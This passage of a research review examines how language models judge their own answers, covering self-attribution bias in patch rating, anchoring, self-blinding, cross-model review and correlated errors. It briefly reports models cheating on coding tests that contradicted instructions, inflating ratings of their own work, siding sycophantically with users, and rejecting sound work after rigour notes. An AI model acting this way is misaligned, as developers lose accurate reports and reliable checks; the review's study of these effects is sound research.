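| Advice | Changed its mind, answer hidden | Changed its mind, answer shown | Confidence gap, answer hidden | Confidence gap, answer shown |
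|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With no advice and its first answer hidden, Gemma switched about 12 per cent of the time (calculated from the averages), because its choices are partly random and small changes to a prompt can change them. When it could see its first answer, it never switched. Researchers can make this comparison because a model has no record of its first answer unless they put one in the prompt. They couldn't do the same with people, who would remember what they had just said.

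#### Measuring confidence

The researchers didn't ask Gemma how sure it was. They read off the scores $x_a$ and $x_b$ that it gave to "a" and "b" as the next token after "My answer is:", and converted them into a confidence:

$$\text{confidence in } a = \frac{e^{x_a/\tau}}{e^{x_a/\tau} + e^{x_b/\tau}}.$$

The number $\tau$ scales down scores that would otherwise imply too much certainty. If "a" leads by 3.3, the confidence is 96 per cent with $\tau = 1$ but 73 per cent with $\tau = 3.3$. Kumaran and colleagues used 3.3 because it best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions.

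Across all kinds of advice, showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. The answer added no information about the city, because Gemma had produced it from knowledge it still had.

#### Too much weight on opposing advice

The ideal reasoner in the table follows Bayes' rule. If Gemma starts with confidence $p$ in its choice and an adviser with accuracy $q$ disagrees, its confidence should become

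$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}.$$

Someone who is 80 per cent sure of an answer and hears a contrary one from an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time should drop to 63 per cent and keep their answer. When Gemma could not see its earlier answer and the adviser disagreed, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall from 80 to about 37 per cent, so it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, its confidence moved only 1.10 times as far as it should have.

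By Bayes' rule, Gemma should abandon its choice only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. An adviser that is right half the time on a two-way question should therefore never change its mind. Yet with its answer hidden, Gemma mostly switched on such an adviser's advice when its own confidence was below 77 per cent. For advisers with accuracies of 60 and 70 per cent, it mostly switched when its confidence was below 92 and 96 per cent respectively.

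Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a heightened sensitivity to contradiction. But when Gemma's answer was hidden, the prompt gave no indication that the advice contradicted it. Gemma may have given all advice too much weight. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of an answer, and treats an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time as if they were right 90 per cent of the time, will lower their confidence 2.9 times as much as they should when the adviser disagrees and raise it 1.7 times as much as they should when the adviser agrees, because confidence has less room to rise than to fall. Giving advice too much weight could therefore account for much of the asymmetry, though not all of it in this example.

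In the bottom row of the table, Gemma is only slightly overconfident when it sees both its own answer and opposing advice, because their effects nearly cancel out. Seeing its own answer makes it too confident, and opposing advice makes it too doubtful. Hiding the answer leaves only the excess doubt, which puts Gemma further from the ideal.

#### Copying and other explanations

Gemma might have kept its visible earlier answers just by copying them. To test this, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even, which Gemma always gets right, and inserted the wrong answer as its earlier answer. Gemma changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when its real answer was left in place, so its response still depended on the question. This doesn't rule out copying on the latitude questions, where Gemma was often uncertain and had less basis for changing the visible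 answer.

The effect also persisted when the cities were fictitious and the prompt listed all the latitudes, so it doesn't depend on Gemma recalling facts. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the visible answer stands in for the evidence behind it. A person who finds yesterday's answer in their notes may reasonably assume they had grounds for it that they no longer remember, but Gemma could consult all of its grounds again.

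Other models behaved similarly, with some differences. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed its answer 18.1 per cent of the time when that answer was shown and 42.6 per cent when it was hidden. GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer without advice, but when given opposing advice, it changed its answer about as often with the answer shown (83.8 per cent) as with it hidden (87.9 per cent).

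### Rating its own work

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an answer more favourably when the conversation implies that the rater produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied this by having models rate the same work in different positions in a conversation. In their main test of correctness, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's tests then showed whether each patch worked.

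The model rated its own patch either in the same response that contained it, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in a user's message. The new conversation was the baseline, and only the patch's position differed between the three settings.

The measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for patches written by GPT-5.

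| Rater and position of the patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, new conversation | 0.99 |
| GPT-5, next turn | 0.92 |
| GPT-5, same response | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, patch in its own previous turn | 0.99 |

When GPT-5 rated patches in a new conversation, it ranked about 1% of pairs in the wrong order. When it rated a patch in the same response that contained the patch, the error rate rose to about 11%.

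This is better evidence than most of the results on models so far, because a change in strictness alone wouldn't produce it. GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, and so became worse at telling them apart. If it had added two points to every rating, the order of the patches and the AUROC would have stayed the same. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference, since a patch that already has a 9 can't gain much. But a developer who relies on the ratings still loses information about which patches work.

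The 0.99 is surprisingly high for a model judging code it had failed to get right. The small models Tsui tested corrected only about one in ten of their own errors when shown them this way. But GPT-5 is a much stronger model, and spotting a faulty patch is easier than fixing it. Some of the failing patches may also have been visibly incomplete.

#### Whose work it is

Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such loss on GPT-5's patches, even when they appeared in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues also had several models rate one another's patches and found that models inflated ratings most when rating their own. They conclude that the bias is strongest when the model actually generated the work, and that models must recognise their own work in some way. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) makes such recognition plausible, reporting that a model, asked about text it had just generated, claimed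 it as its own with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88.

The paper's main text describes the comparison between models as placing another model's work in the rater's turn. According to the appendix, the researchers told the rater that a different model had written it. If they did both, the bias may have shrunk because of what they told the rater, not because the rater failed to recognise the work.

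#### Essays and multiple-choice questions

Khullar and colleagues asked ten models to rate how harmful essays on ethical dilemmas were. The models hadn't written the essays, but each essay was presented either neutrally or as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues write that favourable shifts were more common than unfavourable ones, but in the averages they publish for each model, only three of the ten were more lenient towards essays presented as their own. The other seven were harsher, with Gemma 3 27B harsher by 2.42 points out of 10. Averaged over the ten models, ratings were about half a point harsher when the essays were presented as the model's own.

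When models wrote short stories about such dilemmas and then rated them, the favourable shift was again largest for their own stories. Position alone therefore doesn't seem to reliably bias ratings of long texts.

The multiple-choice test distinguishes a model's preference for its own choice from a general preference for any filled-in answer. The model rated every option, chose one, and rated them all again. In other versions, the researchers filled in a different option as the choice. The model's ratings shifted more in favour of its real choice, for both correctness and harmfulness. Equal shifts for any filled-in option would have meant that the model was only anchoring on what it saw. The researchers included 1,000 questions with no right answer to limit the influence of knowledge. The effect was weaker than in the coding test and varied more between models.

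#### More reasoning

The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated code for security risks, and found no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning got longer. They suggest that long reasoning puts distance between the model and the text it is rating, so that the text is less clearly a continuation of its own work. They tested only one model on one task, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

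### Answers the model never gave

Other researchers have put answers the model didn't generate in its turn, which isolates the effect of where an answer appears. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and presented each of the four options, one at a time, as the answer. They placed the answer either in the model's turn or in the user's message, and the model then said how confident it was that the answer was correct.

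All six open models in the study were more confident in answers that appeared in their own turn. The average gap was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for the models' confidence. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points. The wording changed along with the position, from "the answer" to "your answer", so both may have contributed to the gap.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving an answer into the user's message before asking about it, because this brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Only one option in four is correct, so a model's confidence across the four should total 100 per cent. It totalled between 198 and 315 per cent when the answers were in the model's turn and between 135 and 243 per cent when they were in the user's. With confidence this high, almost anything that lowered it would have improved the result, including cutting every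 figure by the same amount. The results show that moving the answer makes a model less confident, but not that the model gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

An inserted answer raised confidence here, although inserted essays often got harsher ratings. The length of the text may explain this odd difference, because an essay contains many signs that the style isn't the model's own, and a single letter such as "B" contains none.

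#### Recognising its own turn

Not every open model internally distinguishes its own turn from the rest of the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text in the model's turn, a user's message and a system message, and compared the model's internal activity. In 13 of 25 open models, the activity for the model's turn was distinct from the activity for the other two. Only seven of those models could also identify the message as their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the message was in its own turn and at most 0.07 when it wasn't.

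No model could identify its own messages without the internal difference, and the researchers could remove the ability by editing that difference out. They also found that the difference affected how models predicted the next word even when nobody had asked about authorship. So a model may treat its own turn differently without being able to identify it as its own. It is less clear what moving an answer between turns would change for the other 12 models.

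#### Effects on a different question

A model's earlier answer can also affect how it answers a later, related question. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's reply to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a related question such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The inserted answer changed the probability of answering "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of 22 open models, and by 71 points in the other.

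Models often shifted away from the inserted answer. In 15 of the models, fewer than half of the question pairs moved towards giving the same answer twice. Some of that is sensible, because someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of pairs that moved towards the same answer was 12 per cent with a system prompt to act as a survey respondent and 81 per cent with one to act as a helpful assistant. The logical relation between the questions can't explain that difference, because the questions and inserted answers were the same.

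Armstrong always put the first answer in the model's turn, so the experiment can't show whether a user's "Yes" would have had the same effect. It does show that the effect of an earlier answer depends on the model, the question and the rest of the prompt. The model doesn't always become more likely to stick with that answer.

### Stated and implied authorship

Kumaran et al. and Khullar et al. seem to disagree about whether it matters what a model is told about the source of an answer. Kumaran et al. repeated the latitude test but told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The model changed that answer 33.2 per cent of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. Crediting the answer to another model removed the choice-supportive bias.

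Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate the risk of patches that contained security flaws. They told a model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't say who wrote it. Each model's average ratings in these three conditions were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. In earlier trials, phrases such as "objectively judge this" had also made little difference.

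Where the answer appeared can explain why the two results differ. Khullar and colleagues varied the stated author only when the patch was in a user's message. In Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment, the first answer was in the model's own turn, and it seems to have stayed there when they credited it to another model. In their supplement, they print only the user's message that followed, which begins "You can see above the original answer to the question". They describe the new wording of that message as the key change to the prompt and don't mention moving the answer.

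| Where the answer sits | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's turn (Kumaran and colleagues) | "Your original answer", or another model's | The bias disappeared when they credited another model |
| A user's message (Khullar and colleagues) | The model's own, another model's, or nothing said | Ratings hardly changed |

On this reading, telling a model that somebody else wrote an answer can cancel the effect of the answer appearing in the model's own turn, but telling it "you wrote this" can't create that effect when the answer appears elsewhere. The two studies' results would then be compatible. However, the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures, and any of these could be the real reason their results differ.

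The new wording in the latitude test was also flawed because it added that the other model's accuracy was "unknown", while still giving the adviser's accuracy as a percentage. The model may have discounted the first answer because of this warning, not because it came from another model. Kumaran and colleagues could check this by showing the model its own answer with a note that its accuracy on such questions is unknown.

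The model also probably did not judge the credited answer more objectively. The visible answer always matched the model's own first choice. A matching answer from a second model is some evidence that the first choice was right, even if all we know about the second model is that it is probably better than guessing. The first model should therefore have changed its answer less often when the credited answer was visible. Instead, it changed its answer about as often as when no answer was visible, so it seems to have given no weight to the second model's answer.

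### "Treat this as another agent's answer"

A common piece of advice is to tell a model to treat its answer as another agent's. Kumaran and colleagues' result suggests that, when the answer is in the model's own turn, this instruction can make the model more likely to change a short answer, but not necessarily more likely to be right. The instruction could do harm if the conversation also contains a contrary opinion. If crediting the answer to another model has the same effect as hiding it, as the overall rates suggest, a model like Gemma would follow most contrary advice, including advice no more accurate than chance.

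Khullar and colleagues' result implies that the instruction will add little if the answer is already in a user's message in a new conversation. Moving the patch out of GPT-5's own turn raised the AUROC of its ratings from 0.92 to 0.99, without any false claim about who wrote the patch.

Asking a model to be fair doesn't seem to be a substitute for moving the text. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), instructing models to be neutral or unbiased barely reduced their self-preference.

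None of these studies clearly tested the instruction on a long piece of work that the model had generated and that was still in its turn, where a developer would most want to use it. Khullar and colleagues' coding test would need only one more condition, in which GPT-5 would rate its patch in the next turn after reading that another model had written it. If its AUROC rose from 0.92 towards 0.99, the instruction would have improved its judgement. If its ratings of working and failing patches fell together and the AUROC stayed at 0.92, the instruction would only have made GPT-5 stricter.

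## Biases that a second look by the same model does not remove

Telling a model that another agent wrote its answer may change how closely the model examines it. But the model still has the knowledge and tendencies that produced the answer, and an anchor such as the 9,400 in the Danube example is still in its context. Changing the stated author should therefore help the model catch careless mistakes more than biases.

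An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, of which 20 are slips and 80 come from a bias it still has when it reviews them. Suppose also that presenting the answers as another agent's raises the share of slips it catches from 20 to 90 per cent, but leaves the share of biased answers it catches at 5 per cent.

| Invented example | Wrong answers | Caught when shown as its own | Caught when shown as another's |
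|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Biased answers | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 8 | 22 |

The model now catches nearly three times as many errors, but 76 of the 78 remaining wrong answers come from the same bias. A study that counted only the total would report a success and miss this pattern.

The earlier algebra assumed that a bias $b$ is the same on every look. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems that improve themselves, lets a reviewer share only a fraction $\lambda$ of it. The difference between the first estimate and the reviewer's is then

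$$x_1 - x_2 = (1-\lambda)\,b + e_1 - e_2.$$

$\lambda$ is 1 when the same judge is used in the same way, so the bias cancels out, and 0 when a reviewer's errors are unrelated to the bias, so all of it remains visible. According to the paper, the choice of model doesn't determine $\lambda$, because models from different families can share a bias, and a model can share less of its own bias when the prompt or task changes.

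This leaves a gap in the argument, because labelling a model's answer as someone else's also changes the prompt. The new label could well reduce a model's bias towards its own answers, since that bias depends on who seems to have written them. There is less reason to expect it to reduce the effect of an anchor in the question. People did see more racial bias in their own Airbnb ratings when the ratings were attributed to an algorithm, but they knew which bias to look for.

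Tsui found that small models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of their own errors when those errors appeared in a user's message. This fits the argument, but nobody sorted the errors into slips and biases, so tests on known biases are more informative.

### Asking again about a biased answer

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 100 questions designed to trigger anchoring. In 60, the model first answers whether a quantity is above or below some number (are there more or fewer than 2,500 fjords in Norway?) and then estimates the quantity. In the other 40, an irrelevant number, such as the one a slot machine stopped on, comes before the question. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the number changed the model's answers by a large and statistically significant amount.

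They then tried several remedies on two small models. In one, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rethink and give a more accurate one. In another, they asked it to work out how it would judge the question if it had not been given a reference value, and then answer again.

| Model | Anchored at first | After "please rethink" | After setting its own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 48.0% | 40.8% |
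| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7% | 38.4% | 24.7% |

Rethinking didn't reduce anchoring overall in either model. The increases amount to a few questions and could be due to chance. For the questions with irrelevant numbers, the measure also counts changes away from the number, so it doesn't measure only anchoring. Llama anchored less when told to set its own criteria, mainly on the higher-or-lower questions, where the anchored share fell from 38.3 to 19.0 per cent. That instruction is more than a prompt to look again, because it directs the model away from the likely cause of the error.

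Larger models did no better in an older study. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 12 forecasting questions, each with a guess from a player of a prediction game. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa, and the player's guess was either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers to the two versions differed by 15.3 degrees, nearly the full 16 degrees between the guesses. A player's guess is some evidence, so giving it a little weight would be reasonable, but GPT-4o practically copied it. Telling the model to ignore the guess left a difference of 15.6 degrees, and having it reflect on its reasoning left 14.9. Neither method worked reliably on the other questions either.

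Showing GPT-4 both guesses at once brought its Ottawa answer to 68.5 degrees, close to the 68 it gave when shown neither. Showing both worked on the eight questions where the guesses fell on either side of the model's unanchored answer, and failed on the other four. The second guess seems to have cancelled out the first without improving the model's reasoning.

#### More reasoning

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether reasoning reduces bias, using seven models and 30 management decisions covering six biases. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't matter. Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that answered directly, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any model. However, the models didn't reason for long. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 averaged about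 118.

Restating every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested for it, but with so few questions the result was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.057$).

Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that had the same direction as in people. Four others leaned the opposite way in all seven models, although the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing (being swayed by how a choice is worded). A reviewer that corrected these answers for the bias people usually show would make them worse.

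#### Naming the bias

Warnings about a particular bias have mixed effects. In *CogBias* (2026), a debiasing instruction raised three models' average accuracy on framing problems from 17.7 to 24.3 per cent. On problems about hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to immediate rewards), it cut accuracy from 42.8 to 21.8 per cent. *SWAY* (2026) reports that telling models to avoid sycophancy (siding with the user regardless of merit) reduced it in some models and increased it in others.

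*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) is more optimistic. In its method, a critic writes an analysis of possible bias in a judge's verdict, and the judge then decides again. The critic can be the judge itself or a separately trained model. Only self-critique tests whether a model can remove its own bias, because a separately trained critic adds something the judge didn't have.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) also found that when users challenged an answer, models with room to reason corrected themselves more often than they wrongly gave in. When replies were too short for the model to finish reasoning, both outcomes seemed to come from the same general readiness to change answers. Huang, Bie and colleagues told their models to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, so those models might also have done better with longer replies.

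### Consulting a copy that never saw the information

A model told to ignore a detail has to work out what it would have decided without that detail. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Brian Christian and Matan Mazor tested whether models can do this.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 on 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender to produce 520 prompts, and also wrote a blinded version of each scenario that mentioned neither. They measured the log odds of "yes", where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

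The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from their answers to the blinded version.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
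| A redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The three instructions reduced some of the average bias towards particular groups, but both models still favoured Black people, and Qwen still favoured women when told to ignore gender or to answer as if it didn't know it. Individual answers moved further from the answers the models gave when that information was left out. On one scholarship application, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67, but when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

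Some of the extra distance probably has little to do with race or gender, since the instructions often made the models more likely to answer yes for everyone. A change in log odds also may not change the decision. Still, the models were clearly poor at predicting what they would have answered without the information.

For the last row of the table, the researchers inserted a redacted version of the scenario as if the model had just written it, and asked the model to consider only that version. The original details were still in the conversation. The model's answers no longer leaned detectably towards particular groups, but they were still far from the blinded ones.

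Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called the copy in only 30 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 per cent. When told not to discriminate, the models almost never called it. When they did call it, they often left "he" or "she" in the prompt.

The researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave each model its copy's answer. Both models usually adopted that answer. This brought their decisions closer to the blinded ones than any other method did, and the decisions no longer significantly favoured any group.

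#### Disputes involving the user

The second test covered 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash up. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts, and the researchers swapped which account they labelled as the user's. Labelling an account as the user's raised the log odds that the model would side with it by 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. Qwen still favoured the user by more than 11 under every instruction. GPT-4.1 favoured the other side by 5.9 when told not to be sycophantic.

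A blinded copy of each model saw only labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", so it couldn't favour the user. But the models were still somewhat sycophantic when deciding whether to adopt the copy's verdict. GPT-4.1 adopted it 83 per cent of the time when it supported the user and 76 per cent when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent.

Christian and Mazor describe the remaining sycophancy as knowing, because the models had seen an unbiased verdict and overruled it. A simpler explanation is that the model making the final decision could still see which side was the user's, so the same bias affected its decision again. A developer could avoid this by using the copy's unbiased verdict directly.

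Unlike relabelling, self-blinding removes the information that triggers the bias. The blinded copy is the same model, but it can't react to a race it isn't shown, so $\lambda$ is 0 for that bias. It may still share every other bias, such as the preference for applications in a formal tone that two Gemma models showed in the loan experiment described earlier. Somebody also has to know which detail to remove, and some details that can bias a decision are relevant to it.

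### Four kinds of reviewer

When a model reviews its work in the same conversation, it has the same training as when it did the work and still sees everything it read and wrote. Starting a new conversation removes its earlier reasoning from view, and using a different model also changes the training. An external check, such as a test or a reference answer, need not share any of the model's biases.

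In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared the first three on 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces and then planted 150 errors in them. The F1 score in the table combines the other two columns. The last four reviewers received the same prompt, which contained only the work.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
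|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |
| Claude, new conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1 |

Only the second review in the same conversation scored significantly differently from a review in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review*, Song's earlier paper on the same material, bases its main conclusion on that comparison. GPT-5.4 found the most planted errors, but a smaller share of the problems it reported were planted errors than in Claude's new-conversation reviews, so it may have found more partly because it reported problems more readily.

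A review by Claude in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two such reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52 per cent on nearly the same material, which was not significantly fewer than the mixed pair found. The mixed pair may therefore have found more than the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it differs from Claude.

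These figures are not very reliable. Song left out one run because its records couldn't be verified, and has no raw output for the other Claude reviews. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs in new conversations, which is a wide spread. The errors were also planted, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a different model would notice Claude's biases.

A different model reviewing the work also has blind spots. Song classed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms as products of the reviewer's training. In most of the 187, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool in the work didn't exist.

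#### Natural errors within and across model families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used natural errors from 37 models solving problems from nine tests. Models judged their own solutions, those of related models (such as another size of Llama) and those of models from other families. Each verifier received a problem and a finished answer, so a model checked its own answer in the same way as another model's.

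They asked how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing solutions until the verifier accepted one. Let $A$ be the solver's accuracy, $t$ the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{At}{At + (1-A)f} - A.$$

Suppose a solver is right 60 per cent of the time and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of its right solutions. Accuracy among the accepted solutions rises only to 63 per cent if the verifier also accepts 80 per cent of the wrong ones, but to 77 per cent if it accepts 40 per cent of them.

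On average, models gained least from checking their own solutions, slightly more from a check by a related model, and most from a check by a model from another family. The better a model was at solving problems, the more of its own wrong solutions it tended to accept. Verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. The shared-bias argument predicts this pattern. A new label can't explain the difference, because the models weren't judging text in their own turn.

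There are other possible explanations. Strong models often check their work as they go. Qwen3 wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of its solutions, so the errors that remained were ones its own checks had missed. Those errors could come from a bias or from hard problems. Also, many of the solutions a strong model checks from other families come from weaker models, whose mistakes are probably easier to spot.

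*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about audio recordings, found the same pattern when models checked individual reasoning steps. Most models, including some of the strongest critics, judged their own reasoning less accurately than other models' reasoning. Only Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B judged their own more accurately.

#### Errors that different models share

Reviewers from other model families can still share the original model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. According to Song's summary, when two models were both wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

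In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, so on about 14 per cent the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

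*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If the three models make errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts cuts the typical error by about 8 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if their errors were independent. Some of the correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the correlation between human forecasters is usually only 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper.

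#### External checks

A model critiquing its own answer can repeat its mistake even when it is given the correct answer. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question, its own answer and the correct answer, and had it write a critique. The model sometimes kept its mistaken view while writing the critique, though the paper doesn't report how often. To fix this, the researchers made the model state the correct answer, and whether its first answer matched, before explaining anything. They report that this significantly reduced the problem.

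Critiques based on correct answers were useful on the whole. When the researchers stored them and showed them to six models working on new questions, average accuracy was 8.1 points higher than without examples. Part of this gain came from the correct answers, since showing similar questions with their answers but no critiques raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

Models also followed false critiques. GPT-5 got 70 per cent of a set of technical medical questions right on its own, but only 0.4 per cent when the critic had been given the wrong answer. Outside feedback helps only if it is reliable. In the latitude experiments, too, models gave opposing advice too much weight.

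An external check must also be outside the model's control, unlike the booking verifier, which a model both wrote and tested. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29 per cent of the tasks, and on 74 per cent after it had kept notes on earlier jobs in which updating an outdated test was the right fix.

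### Stricter criticism and false alarms

Liang and colleagues also showed that a call for rigour can lead models to reject sound work. In their experiment, published in November 2026, users told five Claude models about a setback caused by uncritical feedback, such as an exam they had failed after a reviewer missed their errors. The models wrote notes for future use, most of which contained a rule for judging the user's work. The researchers then loaded the notes into new conversations and asked the models to evaluate 40 sound arguments.

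Without notes, every model reported flaws in at most 4 per cent of the arguments. With notes, the figure was 64.5 per cent for Sonnet 5, 60.5 for Opus 4.7, 53.9 for Fable 5 and 45.8 for Opus 4.8. All five models also gave lower grades to fully correct mathematical proofs.

The notes could have improved discrimination only if the models had also caught many more real flaws. Without notes, Fable 5 caught about 81 per cent of the fallacies in a separate set of flawed arguments, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.6 with a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. To keep the same $d'$ with a false-alarm rate of 53.9 per cent, it would have to catch 99.7 per cent of them. This comparison is rough because the flawed and sound arguments come from different sets, but it suggests that the notes did more than shift the criterion.

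A choice between two poems gives clearer evidence. When the user's poem was the stronger of the two, Opus 4.7 preferred it 55 per cent of the time without the notes and 24 per cent with them. A general increase in strictness would have applied to both poems and cancelled out, so the notes must have made the model harsher on the user's work specifically.

Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. With such notes, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29 per cent of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22 per cent, and Sonnet 5 chose the user's weaker poem 84 per cent of the time, up from 52.5 per cent. Neither kind of note contained information about the work under review.

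Telling a model to treat an answer as a stranger's could act like a rigour note. Suppose the 100 wrong answers in the invented example came from a set of 1,000, so that 900 were right. Relabelling caught 14 more errors. If the model fixes every error it catches and spoils every right answer it rejects, the benefit disappears once relabelling makes it reject 14 more right answers, or about 1.6 per cent of the 900.

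### What a test of relabelling must measure

To test whether a model judges its own answers differently when they are presented as another agent's, researchers should use answers the model actually gave, both right and wrong. They should keep the answers the same and change only the stated author. They should separately vary whether the answers appear in the model's turn or in a user's message, and should not show a competing answer next to them.

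For slips, researchers can grade each answer as right or wrong, then record what share of each group the model rejects, which gives $d'$ and the criterion. They should also record how many final answers are right.

Single answers don't reveal a bias such as anchoring, so for that they need to compare groups of answers. If $m_{\text{high}}$ and $m_{\text{low}}$ are the median answers after a high anchor $a_{\text{high}}$ and a low anchor $a_{\text{low}}$, the usual index is

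$$I = \frac{m_{\text{high}} - m_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}.$$

Suppose the model's median estimate of the Danube's length is 4,000 km after it reads the number 9,400 and 2,200 km after it reads 400. The index is then 1,800 / 9,000, or 0.2. If a reviewer lowers every estimate by 500 km, the index is still 0.2. But the high-anchor median would now be 3,500 km, closer to the river's true length of about 2,850 km, so a study that tested only high anchors would appear to show a reduction in bias.

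The researchers should also include an atlas, a different model, and a fresh copy of the same model that never sees the anchor. If a new label improves $d'$ on slips but leaves $I$ at 0.2, while the fresh copy brings $I$ close to zero, the shared-bias argument is right about anchoring. If the label alone lowers $I$ substantially, the argument is wrong, at least for anchoring.

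## Whether the human explanation applies to models

The advice to present a model's answer as another agent's gets some of its appeal from psychology. People are lenient judges of themselves and do better with some distance, so perhaps models will too. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. People miss their own biases more than other people's.
2. Models miss their own errors more than errors from other sources.
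3. The two gaps have similar causes.
4. Gaps with similar causes respond to the same remedies.

If all four hold, a change of apparent author that helps people should help models.

### People and their own biases

One objection to the claim about people is that the surveys only collected ratings and didn't show anyone missing a bias. The group averages imply that some of the ratings are wrong, but the Airbnb experiments are better evidence. They support a weaker form of the claim, that people report less bias in their own judgements than in identical judgements labelled as someone else's.

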